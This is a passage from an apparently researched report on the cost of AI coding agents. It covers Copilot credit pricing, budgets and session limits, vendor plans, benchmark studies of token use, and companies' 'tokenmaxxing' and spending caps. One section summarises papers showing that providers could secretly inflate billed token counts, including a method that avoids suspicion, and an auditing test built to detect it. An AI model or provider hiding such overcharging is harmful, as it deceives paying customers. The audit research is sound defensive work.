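A company that based its budget on its summer bills could easily have budgeted too little. For a company with 50 Business users, the monthly pool shrank from 150,000 credits to 95,000 in September. If the company had been using the whole pool and changed nothing, its monthly bill rose by $550.

### What 1,500 credits buy

*The Agentic Bill Comes Due* gives the example of a task with 250,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens. At Copilot's June prices, the task cost 185 credits on GPT-5.5 and 27.75 on MAI-Code-1-Flash, a small Microsoft model. GPT-5.5 output cost about $30 per million tokens, so the task's output cost 60 cents and the remaining $1.25 was for input. A month of Pro credits would have paid for eight such tasks on GPT-5.5 or 54 on the Microsoft model.

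The price list that GitHub published in November no longer includes either model, so the table applies the same calculation to models that are on the list. The last column assumes that 90% of the input comes from the cache, close to the 92% in the translation of Bun.

| Model | Credits without caching | Whole tasks per 1,500 credits | Credits with 90% of input cached |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.5 | 428 | 1.5 |
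| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | 7.4 | 202 | 3.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 70 | 21 | 28.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 140 | 10 | 57 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 350 | 4 | 154 |

The most expensive model in the table costs 100 times as much per token as the cheapest. The gap in cost per job could be wider or narrower, because models need different numbers of tokens for the same job. A weak model that keeps repeating failed attempts might use five times as many tokens as a stronger one.

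Some listed prices are also temporary. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon model costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens until December 1, when both prices double. A team that chose it in November because it cost half as much as Opus 5.5 would lose that saving a few weeks later.

### What happens when the credits run out

Under the old scheme, users who ran out of premium requests got slower or weaker help for the rest of the month. GitHub ended that fallback in June. A user who reaches a budget limit now loses every Copilot feature that uses credits, including the agents, until the next billing month or until someone raises the limit. Only code completion and similar editing suggestions still work.

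GitHub's *Budgets for usage-based billing* describes two kinds of budget. A budget for an individual user covers all of that person's credits and always blocks further use at the limit. A budget for a department or a whole company covers only spending beyond the included pool, and charges continue past the limit unless an administrator turns on a separate setting.

A company budget doesn't include licenses, so a manager could also mistake it for a cap on the total bill. In GitHub's example, a firm pays $7,600 a month for 400 Business licenses and sets a budget of $5,000. If it has turned on the hard stop, its maximum bill is $12,600.

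These caps limit what the buyer spends, but they apply whether or not the work is finished. If the shop's programmer reached the limit halfway through the rename, the agent could leave 15 files with the new name and 15 with the old one.

A session limit handles this better. As GitHub's *Set AI credit session limits in Copilot CLI and SDK* (2026) explains, the user sets a maximum before starting, and the agent wraps up when it reaches that maximum. The user can then raise the limit and continue from the same point. The final cost may slightly exceed the maximum, because GitHub learns what a model response costs only after the response is finished.

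### Cursor, Codex and Claude Code

Other vendors have made similar changes. Cursor's $20 plan once included 500 requests a month. In 2025 the company replaced this allowance with a plan it advertised as unlimited. Stropek reports, however, that users who chose a particular model had to pay from a credit balance, and that $20 then bought only about 225 requests. Cursor also added a $60 plan with three times the basic limits and a $200 plan with 20 times those limits. By April 2026, according to LeadDev, Cursor and its competitor Windsurf had both moved to monthly credits or quotas.

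OpenAI charges for Codex in several ways. LeadDev reports that OpenAI moved business customers to explicit per-token prices. Other subscribers pay a flat fee and have two usage limits, one per five-hour period and one per week. Clubic's *OpenAI corrige une erreur et réduit votre quota Codex avec GPT-6.2* reports that from December, ChatGPT and Codex will share a single allowance measured in tokens for Plus, Pro and Business subscribers.

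A mistake by OpenAI in November shows how hard it is to check how much use a flat fee buys. After launching GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, the company undercounted most subscribers' use of the two models. When it corrected the error, allowances ran out 40% faster with Astra and 25% faster with Sol. Subscription prices stayed the same, and OpenAI didn't charge for the use it had missed. But one subscriber complained that the calculation was too opaque to tell whether OpenAI had fixed a bug or raised its price.

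Anthropic sells Claude Code through subscriptions with usage limits, and charges by the token for customers who connect to its models directly. LeadDev reports that customers with heavy coding workloads now often need to pay for tokens on top of a subscription. Longer sessions bring Anthropic more money from customers who pay by the token but cost it money on subscriptions, so the same product can give it opposite incentives.

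### Selling work that the buyer can't judge

A car owner who pays for a new gearbox usually can't tell, even afterwards, whether the old one needed replacing. Economists call services like this credence goods. A coding agent's work is similar. The customer can see that the agent ran the test suite eight times, but probably doesn't know whether three runs would have been enough. A seller who charges by the token earns more from the five extra runs even if they weren't needed.

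Charging by the token can weaken a vendor's incentive to make its agent more efficient, even if nobody designs the agent to waste tokens. A vendor that finds a way to shorten sessions by a third has less reason to release the improvement quickly if doing so would cut its revenue from those sessions by a third.

Default settings raise the same problem. In August, GitHub (2026) announced that Copilot's review bot would use its "Balanced" effort level by default. GitHub estimates that a review costs about 25 cents on the lowest setting, $1.50 on Balanced and $10 on the highest. A more thorough review may be well worth $1.50, but customers would find that hard to judge, partly because GitHub chooses the model for each review and doesn't disclose its choice.

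Researchers have studied a narrower version of the problem, in which the provider lies about the number of tokens. This is possible because the same text can be divided into tokens in several ways. A model might produce "shipping_address" as two tokens, and a dishonest provider could report four without changing the text the customer sees.

*Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) shows that charging per token gives providers a financial incentive to overstate the token count, and that customers can't prove or even know that this has happened. The researchers built a method for inflating the count without raising suspicion, and it cost less to run than the extra charges would have brought in.

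They also show that the only way to remove the incentive is to charge in proportion to the number of characters. "Shipping_address" has 16 characters no matter how the provider splits it into tokens. The provider's profit would then vary from token to token, since some tokens are longer than others, but the paper gives a way to set the price that keeps the average profit the same.

Charging by the character would do little about unnecessary work, though. An agent that runs the tests five more times than it needs to still produces text, and the customer would pay for every character. The paper is also limited to the model's output, while most of the tokens in a long agent session are input.

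Another possible remedy is an outside auditor. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) presents a test in which the auditor sends a provider a series of queries, one at a time, and checks the reported token counts. The test is based on martingales, which are mathematical models of fair games. In tests of this type, the auditor keeps a score that starts at 1, never falls below zero and does not tend to rise if the provider is honest. An honest provider's score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, so the auditor can treat a score of 20 as strong evidence of cheating.

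Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that their test always catches a provider that misreports tokens, whatever method it uses, and seldom accuses an honest one. Both papers show that inflating token counts would be possible and profitable, at least until it was discovered, but neither gives evidence that any company has done it.

### Competition, caps and visible usage

Competition gives sellers a reason to keep sessions short even when they charge by the token. In October GitHub launched Copilot Fusion, which sends each prompt to one or more models depending on its difficulty. Free Press Journal's *GitHub Launches Copilot Fusion, Claims To Offer Cheaper AI Coding* describes one arrangement that starts with a cheap model and uses a stronger one only if the first draft fails a quality check.

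GitHub says Fusion scored within two points of Claude Code running Opus 5.5 on one index of coding ability, with about half the tokens and half the cost per task. These are the company's own figures, but GitHub charges customers for the tokens Fusion uses, so it would have no reason to advertise lower use if it only wanted larger bills.

Competition puts the most pressure on figures that buyers can compare, such as the average cost of a benchmark task. It puts less on the cost of a particular session, because a buyer who uses one agent for a job doesn't see what the same job would have cost with another. Switching also takes effort once a team has written its instructions and rules for one product.

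Spending caps limit the cost of an overlong session, but they are only useful if the buyer knows roughly what the job should cost. If the buyer sets a $10 cap on a rename that should cost $4, the seller can waste $6 before reaching the cap.

Seeing their usage helps buyers form that expectation. Copilot now shows how many credits a user has spent, and a team that records the cost of 50 similar tasks would soon notice if the next ten cost twice as much. But the display can't show whether a task required all the credits the agent used.

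### Anthropic's changes to Claude Code's defaults

A flat fee gives the seller the opposite incentive, because every token it saves adds to its profit. The buyer may get less careful work without noticing. Stropek reports that some Cursor users suspected this in 2025, though they had no proof. They said the agent kept stopping partway through tasks under the new limits but worked normally once they paid for actual use.

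A better-documented case appears in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which describes three changes by the company that made Claude Code worse in March and April 2026. None of them affected customers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API.

In the first change, on March 4, Anthropic lowered the default "effort" (how much the model thinks before it answers) from high to medium because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In its internal tests, medium effort was slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks, and it made users' allowances last longer.

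Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the effort setting easier to find, but most people stayed on medium, which shows how much a vendor's choice of default matters. On April 7 the company restored high effort as the default. Opus 4.7, released on April 16, got an even higher default.

In the second change, on March 26, Anthropic began removing the model's old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so that resuming them after the cache had expired would use fewer tokens and cost less. Because of a bug, the program kept removing reasoning on every later turn. The agent went on working without the reasoning behind its earlier choices, so it repeated itself and used tools in odd ways.

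The bug probably also raised the cost that the change was meant to reduce, because removing text on every turn caused repeated cache misses. Anthropic thinks these misses explain why some users' allowances ran out faster than expected. The faulty code had passed several human and automated reviews, as well as automated tests, and the company took more than a week to find the cause.

The third change, on April 16, was an instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and usually no more than 100 in a final answer. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and removed the instruction after four days.

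All three changes reduced computing per task, or were meant to, which fits the flat-fee argument. But Anthropic's stated reasons, mainly delays and wordy answers, are also plausible, and it reversed the changes within five weeks. The case is better evidence that a decline in quality is hard to notice. Anthropic's own staff used the product every day and could not at first reproduce what customers were reporting, so a customer with ten programmers would have little chance of proving a decline.

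### The cost of an accepted change

A buyer cares less about the price of an attempt than about the price of a change that is good enough to merge. Let M be the model's cost for one attempt, R the cost of reviewing it, and p the chance that the reviewer accepts it. If every attempt has the same chance and the team keeps trying until one succeeds, it will need 1/p attempts on average. The expected cost of an accepted change is therefore

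(M + R) / p.

Suppose the shop uses the 250,000-token task from the table, without caching. MAI-Code-1.1-Flash costs 7.4 cents per attempt and GPT-6.1 Sol costs 70 cents. A programmer who earns $60 an hour spends 15 minutes on each review, which adds $15. The acceptance rates, 50% for the cheaper model and 70% for the more expensive one, are invented.

| | MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
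| Model cost per attempt | $0.07 | $0.70 |
| Review cost per attempt | $15.00 | $15.00 |
| Chance of acceptance | 50% | 70% |
| Cost per accepted change | $30.15 | $22.43 |

The cheaper model costs about a third more overall because the programmer reviews two attempts on average instead of 1.4. It would need an acceptance rate of about 67% to match the other model's cost. In this example, a drop of less than three percentage points in the acceptance rate cancels out a saving of almost 90% on the model.

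The result depends on how review and model costs compare. If the shop relied entirely on a review bot at $1.50 per attempt, the two models would cost almost the same per accepted change, $3.15 and $3.14. Expensive sessions can reverse the result. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code reached about $19 per pull request. If the stronger model cost $19 per attempt and the weaker one $2, with review still at $15 and acceptance rates unchanged, an accepted change would cost about $49 with the stronger model and $34 with the weaker one.

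A team can estimate p from its own records as the share of each model's attempts that it accepted on similar work. The count should include attempts that programmers threw away before opening a pull request, since those cost money too. The formula is approximate, because a second attempt often fails for the same reason as the first, and a reviewer can reject an obviously broken change in a minute.

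It also leaves out the cost of faults in accepted changes. To include this, the team can add q × D, where q is the share of accepted changes with a serious fault and D is the average cost of repairing the damage. Suppose a broken sales report costs the shop $500 to put right, and 4% of the cheaper model's accepted changes contain such a fault, compared with 2% of the more expensive model's. This adds $20 per accepted change for the cheaper model and $10 for the more expensive one.

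## Measurements of what agents spend tokens on

Estimating what a coding task will cost requires knowing how many tokens the agent will use, as well as the price per token. Researchers have tried to measure token use by recording every request that agents make on benchmark tasks. The number of tokens can differ a great deal even between two attempts at the same task.

### Where the tokens go

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, four times per task, for 16,000 runs. All the models used the same harness, OpenHands. The newest of them, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, date from late 2025, so the token counts may not hold for agents on sale a year later.

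On an average task, an agent used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chatbot conversation about code. Most of the cost came from resending input, even with caching.

Bai and colleagues sorted Claude Sonnet 4.5's turns into phases. The agent spent about 10% of its turns setting up, 30% exploring the project, 34% fixing the code, 17% testing the fix and 10% finishing off. Reading from the cache was the largest cost in every phase. In one run they followed turn by turn, this cost rose slowly and steadily, while sudden jumps in cost came when the agent opened a file, ran tests or wrote a script.

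Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction*, found a similar pattern in actual bills. They analyzed 2,848 of the 2,908 Claude Code runs in their main experiment, which covered 103 tasks and used three Anthropic models from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.8.

| Part of the bill | Share |
|---|---|
| Writing text to the cache | 44.3% |
| Reading text from the cache | 35.4% |
| Output | 10.4% |
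| Uncached input | 1.3% |
| Unexplained | 8.7% |

The two cache rows make up about 80% of the bill, or 87% of the part that Weinberger and Hozez could reconstruct from token counts. The part they couldn't reconstruct probably includes some hidden reasoning, since it grew with the effort setting for Haiku 4.5.

Cache writes cost more in total than cache reads in these runs, unlike in Bai and colleagues' data, probably because the runs were short. Writing a token to the cache cost 1.25 times the ordinary input price and reading one cost a tenth of the input price, so reads cost more in total only when the agent reads more than 12.5 tokens for each one it writes. These runs averaged 117,000 tokens read and 12,000 written, or about ten to one. The 50-turn session in the first section's example has a ratio of 28 to one, so reads cost more there.

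### Two runs of the same task

Token use varies widely between tasks. In Bai and colleagues' data, the task that used the most tokens averaged about 7 million more per run than the task that used the fewest. Token use also varied when the same model ran the same task four times. On average, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another.

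Both figures can be right because the first is an average over 500 tasks. If the ratio were 1.7 on 99 tasks and 30 on the hundredth, the average would be about 2. A user will seldom see a 30-fold difference, but a company that runs thousands of jobs can expect a few. Runs also varied more on tasks that used more tokens, so costs are hardest to predict for expensive tasks.

Models choose their words partly at random, so two runs of the same task can start by opening different files. If one run follows a false lead early, every later turn costs more.

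### Spending and success

Bai and colleagues ranked each model's four runs on each task by cost to see whether extra spending improved the results. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then leveled off. When they ranked the runs by output tokens instead, accuracy fell in the runs with the most output tokens.

In the more expensive runs, the agent repeatedly viewed and edited the same files. This repetition could be a cause of the high cost or a symptom of a run that was already going badly. Either way, a user can watch for it during a session.

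The models also tended to use more tokens on tasks they failed. There were 230 tasks that all eight models solved and 100 that none solved. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used up to half a million more tokens on the unsolved tasks than on those that all eight solved, while Kimi-K2 used about 2 million more. Bai and colleagues suggest that models lack a reliable way to detect that they can't solve a task, so they keep exploring and retrying.

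Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each used over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5. The models ranked in much the same order by token use on the tasks they all solved as on those they all failed, which suggests that the difference comes from how each model works. Kimi-K2 had the highest cost and the lowest accuracy.

*Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) found no clear link between cost and success on a different kind of work. Each of its 65 tasks starts with an application made of several cooperating programs, which the researchers deliberately slowed down. The agent has to find and fix the cause, and its score is the percentage of the lost speed it recovers. The researchers tested three models in three harnesses, and each of the nine combinations attempted every task three times.

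Across the nine combinations, token cost and score had a correlation of −0.20 (p = 0.60). With only nine points, a correlation must reach about ±0.67 to be significant at the 5% level, so this result can't rule out a moderate relationship. Still, it gives no support for assuming that a more expensive combination will do better. The most expensive one, Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had the lowest score.

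Some of these agents might have done better if they had used more tokens. On average they stopped after 6% to 15% of the two hours allowed. Nearly half of the runs that scored zero made valid changes that didn't make the application any faster. Zhang and colleagues gave one combination a tool for measuring where the time went, and its score rose from 39.4 to 47.7, though they ran this version only once per task. Using tokens to take a measurement probably helps more than using them to read the same file a fifth time.

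Users can also pay for more attempts. Running each task three times and keeping the fastest valid result would raise the average score from 34.8 to 53.7, at three times the cost. This only works when the user can tell which result is best. Speed is easy to measure, but the shop's owners might not notice which of three renames had broken the sales report.

### Why trimming text can raise the bill

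Several add-ons for coding agents aim to save money by shortening the input, which makes up most of the cost. Weinberger and Hozez compared plain Claude Code with three add-ons, using identical copies of each project and a random order.

| Add-on | What it does | Change in cost (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| RTK | Shortens command output by fixed rules | −2.7% (−5.6% to −0.1%) |
| RTK-ML | Also groups and ranks search results | +6.8% (+2.8% to +11.3%) |
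| Headroom | Processes requests on their way to the provider | +48.4% (+42.3% to +55.0%) |

Agents succeeded in 96% to 98% of their runs in each of the four groups. RTK-ML removed about 38% of the text that tools returned, but the bill went up. RTK's small saving is uncertain because it could be due to chance on the tasks the researchers set aside to confirm their results.

These add-ons performed poorly partly because tool output accounted for only 3.3% of the cost, so removing 38% of it could save at most about 1.3% of the total. About three-quarters of the cost came from the harness's own instructions and tool descriptions, which the add-ons can't shorten.

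The other reason is that an extra turn can easily cost more than the trimming saves. Suppose the shop's agent searches for "addr" and gets 3,000 tokens of results, and an add-on cuts them to 1,000. At the Claude Opus 5.5 rates used earlier, storing 2,000 fewer tokens saves 1 cent, and not rereading them on the next 20 turns saves another 0.8 cents.

But the add-on has removed the line that shows the delivery company's label, so the agent takes another turn to look for it. That turn rereads a 60,000-token prompt (1.2 cents), generates 500 tokens (1 cent), and adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation, which cost 1.8 cents to store and then reread 20 times. The extra turn costs 4 cents, more than twice the 1.8 cents the trimming saved.

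The records fit this explanation. With RTK-ML, agents made their first edit almost one turn later than with plain Claude Code and repeated more searches. They spent less on searching and more on diagnosis, editing and testing. However, the published changes for each phase add up to far more than the 6.8% overall increase, so they are better evidence of the direction of each change than of its size.

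Trimming can also cause errors. In an earlier test, agents sent search results to another program that counted the matches in each file. RTK-ML had changed the format of the results, so the counts were wrong. This caused all four failures that Weinberger and Hozez attributed to trimming. They fixed the problem before the main experiment.

In a separate test with a simpler agent that had only one attempt, compression cut the cost by 59%. But the agent had to mark where each edit belonged by quoting the existing code exactly, and compression had altered some of that code. Its edits could be applied to the files in 15 of 40 tasks, down from 27 without compression.

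Weinberger and Hozez work for PointFive and set up all the add-ons without help from the vendors. The add-ons might have performed better if configured differently, particularly Headroom, whose inner workings the two couldn't observe.

### Differences between harnesses and languages

Headroom had the opposite effect in OpenAI's Codex. When Weinberger and Hozez tested it there on 40 tasks, the estimated cost fell by 12.5% with the same number of successes, but the runs took more than three times as long. Headroom recorded no compression, so the saving must have come from something else, possibly its effect on caching. Users therefore can't assume that an add-on will have the same effect in a different harness.

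Zhang and colleagues' data suggest that the harness can affect cost more than the model does. To reflect prices, they counted an output token as four ordinary input tokens and a cached input token as a tenth of one. On this scale, Claude Code used 1.31 million tokens per task, OpenHands 0.58 million and OpenCode 0.47 million. The averages for the three models differed much less, from 0.70 to 0.84 million.

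The choice of model affected scores more than the choice of harness. GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Max beat DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 12.7 and 9.3 points, while the differences between harnesses were about 3 points or less and could be due to chance. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Claude Code used nearly five times as many tokens as OpenCode and still scored lower. Anthropic designed Claude Code for its own models, but Zhang and colleagues tested none of them, so the gap may be smaller for most Claude Code users.

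Token use also varied substantially between programming languages in a study by Wu, Anderson and Guha at Northeastern University, described by Bhati. The study compared five models on problems of equal difficulty in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml. In the less familiar languages, agents repeatedly wrote code that didn't compile, and they sometimes fell back on writing a prototype in Python. They also wasted tokens revising solutions that already passed the tests.

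### Why agents can't give a reliable quote

Neither people nor coding agents have been good at estimating the cost of an agent's task before it starts.

SWE-bench Verified includes experts' estimates of how long each task would take a professional programmer. Bai and colleagues compared these estimates with token use and found a Kendall's tau of 0.32. A value of 1 would mean that, in every pair of tasks, the one experts rated harder also used more tokens, and 0 would mean no relationship. Of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. Of the tasks rated at over an hour, 11.1% used fewer tokens than the average task rated at under 15 minutes.

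Each agent was also asked to forecast its own token use. It could explore the project and run its tests, but had to finish with an estimate instead of a fix. The best correlation between forecast and actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, which accounts for about 15% of the variation (0.39²). Most models predicted input tokens even less accurately, although input makes up most of the cost.

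All the models also underestimated their token use. When Bai and colleagues removed a sample forecast of about 1.3 million tokens from the prompt for two models, the underestimates got worse, so the sample doesn't seem to have lowered the estimates. The correlations also fell, to between 0.12 and 0.21.

Making a forecast also costs money. With Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, the forecast cost more than twice as much as the task. With GPT-5.2, it cost less than 6% as much as the task, so a rough warning from such a model might still be worth having. Bai and colleagues suggest that vendors could use forecasts to ask for approval before an expensive job.

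The total cost of many jobs is much easier to forecast than the cost of one. Suppose jobs cost $4 on average, with a standard deviation of $4. If the jobs are independent, the average over 100 of them has a standard deviation of only 40 cents. A vendor with thousands of customers could therefore offer a fixed price for a type of job and rely on the average, but the shop has only one rename, and its cost could be far from the average.

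### When a hard stop saves money

Even if nobody can predict what a run will cost, a user can limit the cost with a hard stop. None of these studies compared runs with and without a hard stop, so any advice about where to set one is an inference from their cost records.

When a session reaches its limit, the user should compare the cost of finishing it with the cost of starting again, and ignore the money already spent. Suppose a fresh attempt at the rename costs $4 and works 70% of the time, so each success costs $5.71 on average. The current session has used $8 and needs another $3. If it has a 20% chance of succeeding, finishing costs $15 per success and the user should stop. At 80%, finishing costs $3.75 per success, so stopping would waste money.

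A run's chance of success is hard to estimate, and the amount spent is a poor guide to it. In Bai and colleagues' main analysis, the most expensive of a model's four runs succeeded about as often as the middle two. A limit that cut off all those expensive runs would have stopped many that went on to succeed.

Signs of repetition are probably more useful. Bhati suggests that a stopping rule could consider whether test results are improving, how often the agent has failed, and how much it rewrites the same code. If the shop's agent has opened the delivery file five times and the same two tests still fail, another turn is unlikely to help. Such a rule would save the most on tasks the agent can't solve, where Kimi-K2 spent its extra 2 million tokens.

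A badly placed limit can stop an agent before it has tested its edits, or before it has made many. In the Sonnet 4.5 runs, setting up, exploring and fixing took 74% of the turns, and most of the testing came after that. Stopping such a run three-quarters of the way through would leave edited files that the agent had hardly checked. If the limit came at 40%, the user would pay for the agent's reading and get almost no edits.

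If the unfinished edits are on a separate branch, the shop can discard them or continue later, but a half-finished change to the live database would break the website. The owners should therefore make sure enough of the budget remains before the agent changes the database, or keep that step out of the session.

Limits also have to suit the size of the job. According to Bhati, runs in SWE-Marathon, the benchmark of very long tasks, averaged 27.2 million tokens. A limit based on small bug fixes would stop most such runs early.

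### What benchmark runs miss about real sessions

Most of these measurements come from runs in which the agent received one prompt and worked alone until it finished. Weinberger and Hozez also examined 41 sessions in which developers worked with Claude Code interactively. These sessions averaged about 97 requests to the model, while a large set of their benchmark runs averaged about ten.

In the longer sessions, the harness's fixed instructions made up about 8% of the input tokens, compared with about 72% of the prompt text in the benchmark runs. The text that an add-on could shorten accounted for roughly 30% of the cost, up from 6% in the benchmark runs. Weinberger and Hozez calculate that trimming might save up to 9% in such sessions, compared with 1.5% in the benchmark runs. They didn't test this, and the cost of any extra turns could grow as well.

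Caching is also more dependable in benchmark runs than in a programmer's ordinary use. Half of the gaps between consecutive runs of the same task were under 11 seconds, and all were shorter than the cache's five-minute lifetime, so a new run could reuse text that an earlier one had stored. A programmer who takes a break longer than five minutes loses that saving.

Users also change what the agent does. Bhati cites SWE-chat, a collection of 6,000 real sessions, in which users corrected, interrupted or otherwise pushed back against the agent in 44% of turns. Only 44% of the code that agents wrote ended up in the users' commits, so the cost per line kept would be more than twice the cost per line generated. An interruption can save money if it stops the agent from pursuing a wrong approach, or add to the bill if the user asks for another feature.

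## How developers and firms respond to metered prices

A company that pays by the token can see how much each programmer's agents cost, but usually not what the programmer used them for. In 2026 several large companies rewarded heavy use as a sign of good work, then began to limit it a few months later. Whether either policy makes sense depends on what the extra spending produces.

### Spending and commits at JetBrains

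The best data on this come from JetBrains, which makes software for programmers. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) compared the tokens that 404 JetBrains engineers used in coding agents with the commits they made over five weeks from late June 2026. JetBrains paid for the tokens and set no spending target, so the study shows how spending relates to commits, but not how engineers respond to a price.

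Engineers who produced similar amounts of code spent very different amounts. The researchers sorted the engineers' weeks into five groups by number of commits. Within each group, a week at the 90th percentile of spending used 39 to 240 times as many tokens as a week at the 10th. Accounting for lines changed, the number of bug-related commits and the number of days with commits reduced the gap only to 58 times. Engineers who spent the most in one week tended to do so in other weeks too.

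Some of this spread comes from differences between people. One engineer may maintain a difficult part of the product and another may just like working through agents. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also compared each engineer's busy weeks with the same engineer's quiet ones. In their model, the tokens an engineer is expected to use in a week are

A × W × (commits)^d

where A is that engineer's usual level and W is a factor that everyone shares that week, such as the release of a new model. If spending rose in step with output, d would be 1. The estimate was 0.26, so an engineer who made 16 commits in a week instead of the usual eight used only about 20% more tokens (2^0.26 ≈ 1.2).

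In weeks when engineers used twice their usual number of tokens, they made about 10% more commits, with a confidence interval of 2% to 25%. A comparison between engineers gave a similar result, with 8% more commits for twice the tokens.

Commits are a rough measure of work, which would make the link look weaker than it is. Agarwal and colleagues corrected for this using the number of changed lines, which raised d to 0.48, still far from 1. Delays don't explain the weak link either, because most commits came within about four working days of the spending.

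The comparison controls for lasting differences between engineers, but it can't show that spending caused the extra commits. As in the Microsoft study of Copilot, easier tasks in some weeks could explain them. The comparison could also understate the benefit of spending, since an engineer stuck on an obscure bug might use a lot of tokens and commit nothing. A company that ordered everyone to double their spending might therefore get much more or much less than 10% more commits.

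### Tokens that lead to no commit

Agarwal and colleagues also estimated how much spending had no connection to the week's commits. They could only calculate a minimum and a maximum, because the records don't link an agent's work to particular commits. The minimum was 3% of all tokens, the share used in weeks with above-median spending and no commits. For the maximum, they used the relationship between spending and commits to predict what each engineer would have spent in a week without commits, which came to about two-fifths of the total.

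The range is wide partly because of the method. A simpler curve would have put the maximum at 89%, but it predicted far more spending in weeks without commits than actually occurred. Even the two-fifths figure is probably too high, because it includes the basic cost of using an agent at all and any help the agent gave with code that the engineer then wrote by hand.

Spending on an agent may be useful even when it doesn't lead to a commit, because developers also use agents for work other than coding. In an anonymous survey of 412 JetBrains employees, technical staff evaluated the two main coding agents. Among the evaluations that covered the past week, staff had used the agent for something other than coding in 89% and for coding in 63%.

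| Use in the past week | Share of evaluations |
|---|---|
| Coding | 63% |
| Analyzing data | 52% |
| Brainstorming | 49% |
| Research | 44% |
| Planning | 39% |
| Learning | 28% |
| Writing | 23% |

In 58% of evaluations, the respondent said that in the past month the agent had let them do work they would otherwise have skipped. Some described fixing bugs in code they had never seen. If the shop's programmer asks an agent which files use the old address field and then decides to postpone the rename, the answer may have been worth the money even though no code changed.

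The survey also gives reasons to expect some waste. Of the 67 people who described how they had lost time, 49% mentioned wrong or poor-quality output. Colleagues also lost time. Among those who answered, 55% had dealt with material from coworkers that they suspected an AI had written, which took an average of 1.6 hours a week.

The reported benefits are less certain than the token counts. The median respondent claimed to save ten hours a week, but METR's first trial showed how wrong such estimates can be. The survey was voluntary, and because it was anonymous, the researchers could not compare anyone's answers with their spending. JetBrains also sells AI coding tools, so some of the use may have been to test its own products.

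Given these results, the cost per commit is a poor guide to how well someone uses an agent. An engineer who makes twice the usual number of commits uses about 1.2 times the tokens, so the cost per commit falls by about 40% without any change in how the engineer works. A new model can raise the cost per commit. In weeks when engineers used only a model released during the study, they used about 45% more tokens for the same number of commits.

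### Contests and minimum targets

Some companies nevertheless rewarded spending directly. A Meta employee built a leaderboard that ranked the 250 heaviest users among more than 85,000 staff and gave them titles such as "Token Legend" (Munis, 2026, *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*). Some employees kept agents running for hours to raise their totals, a practice known as "tokenmaxxing".

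Total use on the leaderboard exceeded 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. In the industry newsletter *The Pulse*, Gergely puts the cost at $900 million at Anthropic's public prices, or more than $100 million after a likely discount. The $900 million figure implies about $15 per million tokens. Munis prices one employee's use at $5 per million, which would make the total about $300 million. If almost all the tokens were cached input at a tenth of that price, the total would be about $30 million. The waste may have been very large, but it can't be calculated from the token count alone.

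Gergely interviewed engineers at several companies. A Microsoft engineer admitted asking an agent questions that the documentation already answered, and having it build features the engineer planned to throw away, because the engineer was afraid of appearing to use AI too little.

An engineer at Salesforce told Gergely that a small program on employees' computers showed their spending next to the minimum the company expected, which in spring 2026 was $100 a month for Claude Code and $70 for Cursor. To reach the minimum, some programmers had agents build things unrelated to their jobs. Others looked up their colleagues' spending and aimed slightly above the average. These interviews show that some people game such targets, but they don't show how many.

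Meta's leaderboard disappeared in April, two days after the press reported on it. Gergely thinks the company may have realized how much waste the leaderboard encouraged, but Meta told Munis that the employee had removed it without being asked. In September, Meta told engineers that it would not use token counts to judge their impact, according to Digital Trends' *Meta is changing how it judges employees after an unusual AI experiment*.

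Meta disputes that it ever judged employees by their use of AI. A spokesperson said it had always evaluated their contributions. But *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准* reports that token use had been among hundreds of measures in its performance system. Both accounts could be true if managers saw employees' token use but were not told to reward it. Employees might still have tried to increase their use.

Fortune (2026) reported in May that Amazon employees worried about managers watching their token use, although the company had said it wouldn't affect performance reviews. Amazon closed an internal ranking that month. Mint's *Amazon warns engineers against ‘tokenmaxxing’* reports that in an October memo, the company called token use a "deeply flawed" measure of how teams use AI. The memo still lets managers consider token use alongside other information, so programmers may not feel entirely free to ignore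 it.

### Budgets and caps

Uber went from encouraging AI use to limiting it in a few months. Its technology chief, Praveen Neppalli Naga, told The Information that the company had already used up its AI budget for 2026. *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months* (Angelo, 2026) reports that this spending followed the introduction of an internal leaderboard that ranked teams by AI use. Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said he couldn't yet connect the growing use of Claude Code with more useful features for customers.

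Willison (2026) points out that Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could have known how popular coding agents would become. Exhausting the budget therefore doesn't prove that the money was wasted.

Uber then limited each employee to $1,500 a month for each coding tool, a spokesperson confirmed in Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). Other companies have set limits too. The table uses figures from Shibu's *Apple Is Reportedly Slashing AI Budgets. Here’s Why Employees Are Worried* (2026). The last column assumes 21 working days a month.

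| Company | Limit per employee | Approximate monthly equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla, from July 2026 | $200 a week | $840 |
| Uber | $1,500 a month per tool | $1,500 per tool |
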